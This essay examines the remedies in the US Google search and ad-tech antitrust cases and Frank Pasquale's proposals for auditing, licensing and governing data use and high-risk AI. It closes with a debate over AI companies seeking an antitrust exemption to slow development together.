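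AI made both judges more cautious. Mehta wrote that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that "pose a threat to the primacy of traditional internet search", as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Brinkema thought AI could threaten the kind of advertising at issue, but accepted that it had affected that market less than it had affected search. Montoya thinks Mehta turned out to be wrong, because Google has used its own AI to strengthen its position in search. Investors also seem unworried, as the share price of Google's parent company rose 45 percent in the year after Mehta's decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), although enthusiasm about AI presumably explains much of that.

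Both judgments set up a technical committee, the device Pasquale recommended in 2013. But Mehta's committee has a different job. Its five members, experts in fields such as AI, economics and privacy, vet the competitors that want Google's data, set safeguards for that data and review disclosures about ad auctions, according to Digiday. Yelp would get little from this committee because its tasks do not include investigating why a website fell in the rankings. Mehta had also thrown out the states' claim about Google's treatment of specialized search sites in 2023, before the trial, for lack of evidence that this treatment harmed competition.

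It is also unclear how much power the committee has. Mehta called it an "instrument" to help the Justice Department and said he did not want to referee minor conflicts, Courthouse News reported. Some critics call it toothless. Others remember that the Microsoft settlement worked better than people expected, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

Neither case is over. Google and the government have both appealed in the search case, and they asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants the verdict reversed. The states want Google banned from paying for default status. Without a ban, they say, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.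 In the ad tech case, the Justice Department said in September that it was still considering its options.

### Would a break-up have worked better?

The best argument for a break-up is that rules of conduct are hard to enforce against software. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that if Google kept all its ad technology, it could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". The government also had evidence that Google devised a new tactic whenever it dropped an old one. Brinkema answered that courts do not break up companies to ensure they never want to break the law again. This may be right as law, but it means the remedy works only if the monitor and the committee notice violations. Selling AdX would have removed Google's main reason to favor it. The European Commission looked at the same conduct and said that only a sale would fix it, as Constantin (2026) reported in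 *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, made the case against break-ups in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021). If a service gets cheaper or better as it grows, he argues, the pieces of a broken-up firm will merge again, collude or fail, and consumers will lose the benefits of scale in the meantime. He prefers remedies such as interoperability, which keep the network whole and let others use it. I find his argument persuasive against splitting Google's search engine into several smaller ones, but weaker against selling AdX, which would have separated two products without dividing either.

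Data sharing has problems of its own. AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* asks how anyone can strip personal details from millions of sensitive searches and still leave data that competitors can use, the same dilemma as with Facebook. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that data sharing does nothing about the payments for default status, which were central to the case. The search study by Allcott and colleagues gives this objection some support, because it suggests that defaults affect Google's market share more than data sharing does. But banning the payments would not by itself change any default, since Apple might choose Google without being paid.

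Barry Lynn, one of the Jeffersonians in Pasquale's essay, called the remedies "cowardice" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*. He still considered the two verdicts a huge victory, and thought years of litigation had kept Google from disruptive takeovers. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer now at Princeton, put more of the blame on the government. He said that when Google claimed separating its systems was nearly impossible, the enforcers had no engineers ready to explain why it was feasible. Pasquale made a similar complaint about the FTC in 2013.

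US enforcers have lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, as Law360 noted in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third was the FTC's suit to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling supports Pasquale's view that the time to stop a merger is before it happens. It also counts against his pessimism, since TikTok became a serious rival without any break-up or interoperability rule.

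Some reformers want structural limits in AI before the market settles. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued for separating cloud computing from the development of AI models, so that a company renting out computing power would not also compete with its customers. The proposal has a mixed result under Pasquale's test. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so a cloud company that invests in an AI lab helps solve a real problem. But the terms that FTC staff warned about, which can expose a lab's confidential information and make it hard for the lab to leave, do not help train a better model. A regulator could forbid those terms and allow the investment, though it would then need someone to check that the companies complied.

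## Why competition policy is part of AI accountability

Almost every remedy Pasquale proposes, short of a break-up, requires someone outside the company to check what its software does. AI accountability requires the same, because the people who run an AI system can hardly answer for it if nobody else can find out what it did. Pasquale gives this shared need for evidence as one reason in his essays for treating competition and accountability together. He also argues that users who cannot leave a service cannot punish it for a harmful algorithm, and that some platforms govern markets and should face checks like those on governments.

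### Records of what the algorithm did

When the FTC closed its Google case in 2013, it had to judge whether Google had changed its rankings to help users or to hurt rivals. Pasquale argues that an agency cannot determine this without records of how the company used data when it changed its algorithm. Similar records would show who bought personal data and whether the company profiled people unfairly, so he wants one monitoring system to serve both privacy and antitrust law. In his view, monitors should study the largest internet companies as closely as those companies study their users, so a company that collects little about its customers would need little monitoring.

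Pasquale models this system on the "accounting of disclosures", a list patients can request under US health privacy law that shows who received their information. It covers the past six years, and each entry gives the date, the recipient, the purpose and a short description of the information. The first list in any 12 months is free and normally due within 60 days. Audit logs can supply the details, since they record who searched a system, what they looked at and where the data went. Pasquale wants logs that nobody can alter and that link each use of data to whoever used it, which he thinks would deter misuse.

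The health rules were a weaker model than Pasquale suggested. They originally exempted disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, which cover most of what a hospital does with a record. Congress removed that exemption for electronic records in 2009, but hospitals objected that they lacked the technology. Pasquale replied that many networks already kept suitable logs. In 2018 the health department still had not finished the regulations and said it planned to withdraw its draft. Monitoring can also expose data. Pasquale mentions an auditor who lost an unencrypted flash drive with the records of 4,500 patients.

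A list of disclosures would not have settled the Google case, because it shows who received data, and Yelp would want to know why its ranking fell. To find that out, investigators need the code changes, the test results and the engineers' reasons. FTC staff had much of this material and still called the search case close, so better records would have let outsiders check the decision but would not have made it easier. Machine learning also makes this harder, because a ranking system that adjusts itself to clicks can demote a site without anyone choosing to.

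### People who cannot leave

In his 2017 essay, Pasquale argues that users can neither leave a dominant platform nor bargain with it. He imagines someone sending Google or Facebook a counter-offer that names a price for better privacy or a different newsfeed. He writes that an employee who read it would probably laugh, but that an automated system would more likely dispose of it. If he is right, public rules have to constrain these platforms.

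The search experiment described earlier suggests that many users could leave Google quite easily but see no reason to. This changes the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a company is unlikely to lose users over a harmful algorithm if they never notice the harm.

Many of the people an algorithm harms were never its owner's customers. Pasquale discusses them in *Licensure as Data Governance* (Knight Institute, 2021). Researchers studied people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease and found distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, too slight for a person to see. A separate program predicted who would develop Alzheimer's with 75 percent accuracy from writing samples alone. An employer or insurer could use such a prediction against someone who had never heard of the company that made it.

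More competition would not help these people much, and it could make things worse. Pasquale describes a lender that offers a cheaper car loan to borrowers who let it download and resell everything on their phones. Rival lenders might have to copy the offer to compete. The company doing the harm may also be small. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, is much smaller than Google but threatens the privacy of people who never signed up for anything. People's inability to opt out is therefore a good reason to regulate algorithms, but it applies in competitive markets too, and it ties accountability to antitrust less closely than Pasquale's argument about evidence does.

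### Private government

Pasquale says a private firm has "functional sovereignty" when it supervises and organizes a market instead of merely taking part in it. His examples in the American Affairs essay are Amazon and Google, which police transactions and settle disputes among buyers, sellers and advertisers. He says governments used to do this work. He wants federal agencies and state attorneys general to monitor whether such platforms give the businesses that depend on them a fair chance to reach customers.

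The comparison with government has limits. Credit card companies and stock exchanges have long settled disputes among their users. Amazon also cannot jail anyone. Its main sanction is expulsion, so its power over a merchant depends on how much business the merchant would lose. Expulsion could force a merchant who makes nearly all sales through Amazon to close.

This argument applies to situations that antitrust law misses. Suppose Amazon's software mistakes an honest seller of phone cases for a fraudster and suspends the account. Amazon gains nothing, and shoppers can still buy phone cases from hundreds of other sellers, so competition hardly suffers. The seller has no antitrust claim worth bringing but still needs an explanation and a way to appeal. A 2019 European Union regulation requires platforms to give business users reasons for a suspension, and requires all but the smallest platforms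 to handle complaints.

Competition can sometimes replace such checks. Pasquale writes that people could worry less about a few executives acting as "a world Supreme Court" for speech if there were many connected social networks. Someone banned from one network could still reach friends through another. Being able to have a ban reviewed matters more when there are fewer alternatives.

### Licensing data use and AI

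The monitoring Pasquale proposed in 2013 would mostly have caught abuses after they happened. By 2021 he thought regulators lacked the staff and money for that, and that large companies treated fines like parking tickets. He proposed that the law make a company show beforehand that its data practices are secure, nondiscriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable, rather than presume they are legal until an agency proves otherwise.

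Large-scale data collectors, brokers and analysts would have to apply. The state would start with the largest firms' most troubling practices and extend the rules to smaller firms later, if at all. For example, a firm that already held sensitive data on more than a million people might have to prove it had basic security before it collected more. Application fees could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration.

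A license would also limit the purposes for which a company could use data. Pasquale builds on a bill from Senator Sherrod Brown that would have let companies use personal data only when strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. Under such a rule, researchers could publish a finding linking tremors in computer mouse use to Parkinson's, but a company could apply it to a person only if it had a means of improving that person's health. As a warning, Pasquale cites prescription databases whose promoters said they would help emergency doctors avoid dangerous drug combinations. Insurers became major users and searched the databases for reasons to deny coverage.

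Pasquale extended the idea to AI with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law professor at Leiden. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposed presuming high-risk AI models unlawful until their developers justified them. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) turned this into a license that a developer would need before selling a system. It used the draft EU AI Act's definition of high risk, which covered AI in products such as cars and medical devices and in fields such as hiring, education and policing. The developer would have to prove that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and has a lawful purpose.

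This requires more than an explanation, because a company could explain exactly how its hiring software scores applicants and still have no good reason to score them that way. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the draft EU law was a step in the right direction because it required an assessment before sale. But they objected that its list of high-risk uses was too rigid, that it lacked a general principle of fairness, and that it did not require companies to publish their justifications.

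Malgieri and Pasquale also give a practical reason to act early. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, many users who had come to rely on the chatbots were distressed. The authority had to choose between tolerating a violation and hurting the people it meant to protect. The gradual start that Malgieri and Pasquale suggest would partly recreate this problem, because it would first demand proof from systems that already affect more than a million people. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days of its launch.

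### The free-speech objection

American courts often treat collecting and publishing information as speech, so a company might claim a constitutional right to analyze data without permission. Pasquale compares the license he proposes to a parade permit, which lets a city keep the streets safe without silencing the marchers. He cites an Illinois court that applied only an intermediate standard of review to a biometric privacy law when Clearview AI challenged it. He also argues that data inside a computer system works differently from ordinary language, because a credit score can trigger a rejection at once, whereas a listener has to interpret a sentence.

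The comparison to parade permits is weak because officials who issue those permits must follow definite standards and may not judge the message, while the officials in Pasquale's proposal would decide whether an inference about a person is "appropriate". In 2011, the Supreme Court also struck down on free-speech grounds a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing.

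Pasquale's comparison with credit law is better. Lenders may not consider race or marital status when they score applicants, and such rules have stood for decades. They regulate the lending decision, regardless of what the lender knows. Requiring a license to make an inference would regulate what a company may find out, and would be much harder to defend in court.

### Does licensing protect incumbents?

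Google can spread the cost of a license application over billions of users, but a start-up cannot. An established company may therefore welcome licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for it in May 2023. Malgieri and Pasquale cite the support of some leading developers as a point in favor of licensing, though it could equally be a warning that licensing would shield those companies from competition.

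Pasquale does not answer this objection directly in the 2021 essay. His best reply is to exempt small firms, and he points to European proposals that would apply only to platforms with about 45 million users. That would protect a start-up, but a company big enough to challenge Google would have to meet the same requirements as Google. He also considers treating existing data practices as already licensed. This would make the incumbency problem much worse, since Google could keep doing what a newcomer would need permission to start.

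### Arms races and the professions

Pasquale's 2020 book, *New Laws of Robotics*, proposes four rules for the people who build and control AI. AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not pretend to be human, should not intensify zero-sum arms races, and should always identify its creators, controllers and owners. The last rule addresses corporate power most directly, because it lets the public identify a company to hold responsible.

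Pasquale's idea of an arms race extends beyond weapons. In the licensing essay, he imagines internet users installing software to smooth out their mouse movements, and companies then finding new ways to detect tremors. Both sides would waste their effort, and richer people would be better able to defend themselves. He cites the book for the view that stopping such races should be a critical goal of technology policy. He therefore cannot simply want more competition everywhere, because some competition is itself an arms race, as when two advertisers track the same customer ever more closely to win the same sale.

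In the 2017 essay, Pasquale accuses the FTC of becoming an "Anti-Labor Department" that pursued ice-skating coaches and church organists while ignoring dominant platforms. The FTC had also warned states against applying some professional rules to LegalZoom, an online legal service. Pasquale wants the agencies to police concentrated capital as intensely as they police cooperation among workers. This matters for AI because licensed professionals can refuse to follow a bad automated recommendation, and they lose some of that independence if the law treats their professional standards mainly as obstacles to cheaper competitors.

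The complaint is partly unfair. One of his examples is the Justice Department's case against services that locate heirs to estates, but the defendants were companies accused of colluding against their customers. Professional rules can also keep prices high without improving quality. The charge that the two agencies spare platforms is out of date, since they sued Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple between 2020 and 2024.

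### The request to slow down together

In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The argument for the exemption is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, while competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law whatever their motives. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had sought a narrower exemption in the annual defense bill earlier that year.

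FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company that feared a race could reasonably want both. A slowdown alone would do little to protect the leaders from competition, because it would give smaller rivals time to catch up. It would protect them if they could bind those rivals too, or set safety requirements that only the leaders could afford. Even without that protection, the leaders could spend less on research and feel less pressure to cut prices.

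Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, accepts that AI needs more safety rules but thinks a bare agreement among competitors to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because they would choose the most profitable pace, which may not be the safest. He prefers a standards body, like those that write electrical and fire codes. Its members could agree not to release products that fail its tests, and insurers could refuse to cover those products. Courts usually allow this if the process is fair, but sometimes it isn't. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a fire-safety association's vote to keep out plastic conduit. An AI standards body run by the largest labs could exclude a cheaper competitor in the same way.

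Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association ban competitive bidding in the name of public safety. An exemption would give AI companies a defense that the Court denied the engineers.

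Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. A top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about such collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they too want safety talks, under a temporary structure until the federal government takes the lead.

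Pasquale's earlier work supports both sides. His opposition to arms races is a reason to slow down, while his account of functional sovereignty is a reason not to let a few companies set everyone else's pace. Government licensing could avoid that conflict by holding every lab to the same public standard, and one of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to an exemption. But the license Malgieri and Pasquale describe would be required before a system goes on sale. A lab could still use an unlicensed model internally to build the next one, so a license meant to slow development would have to apply earlier.
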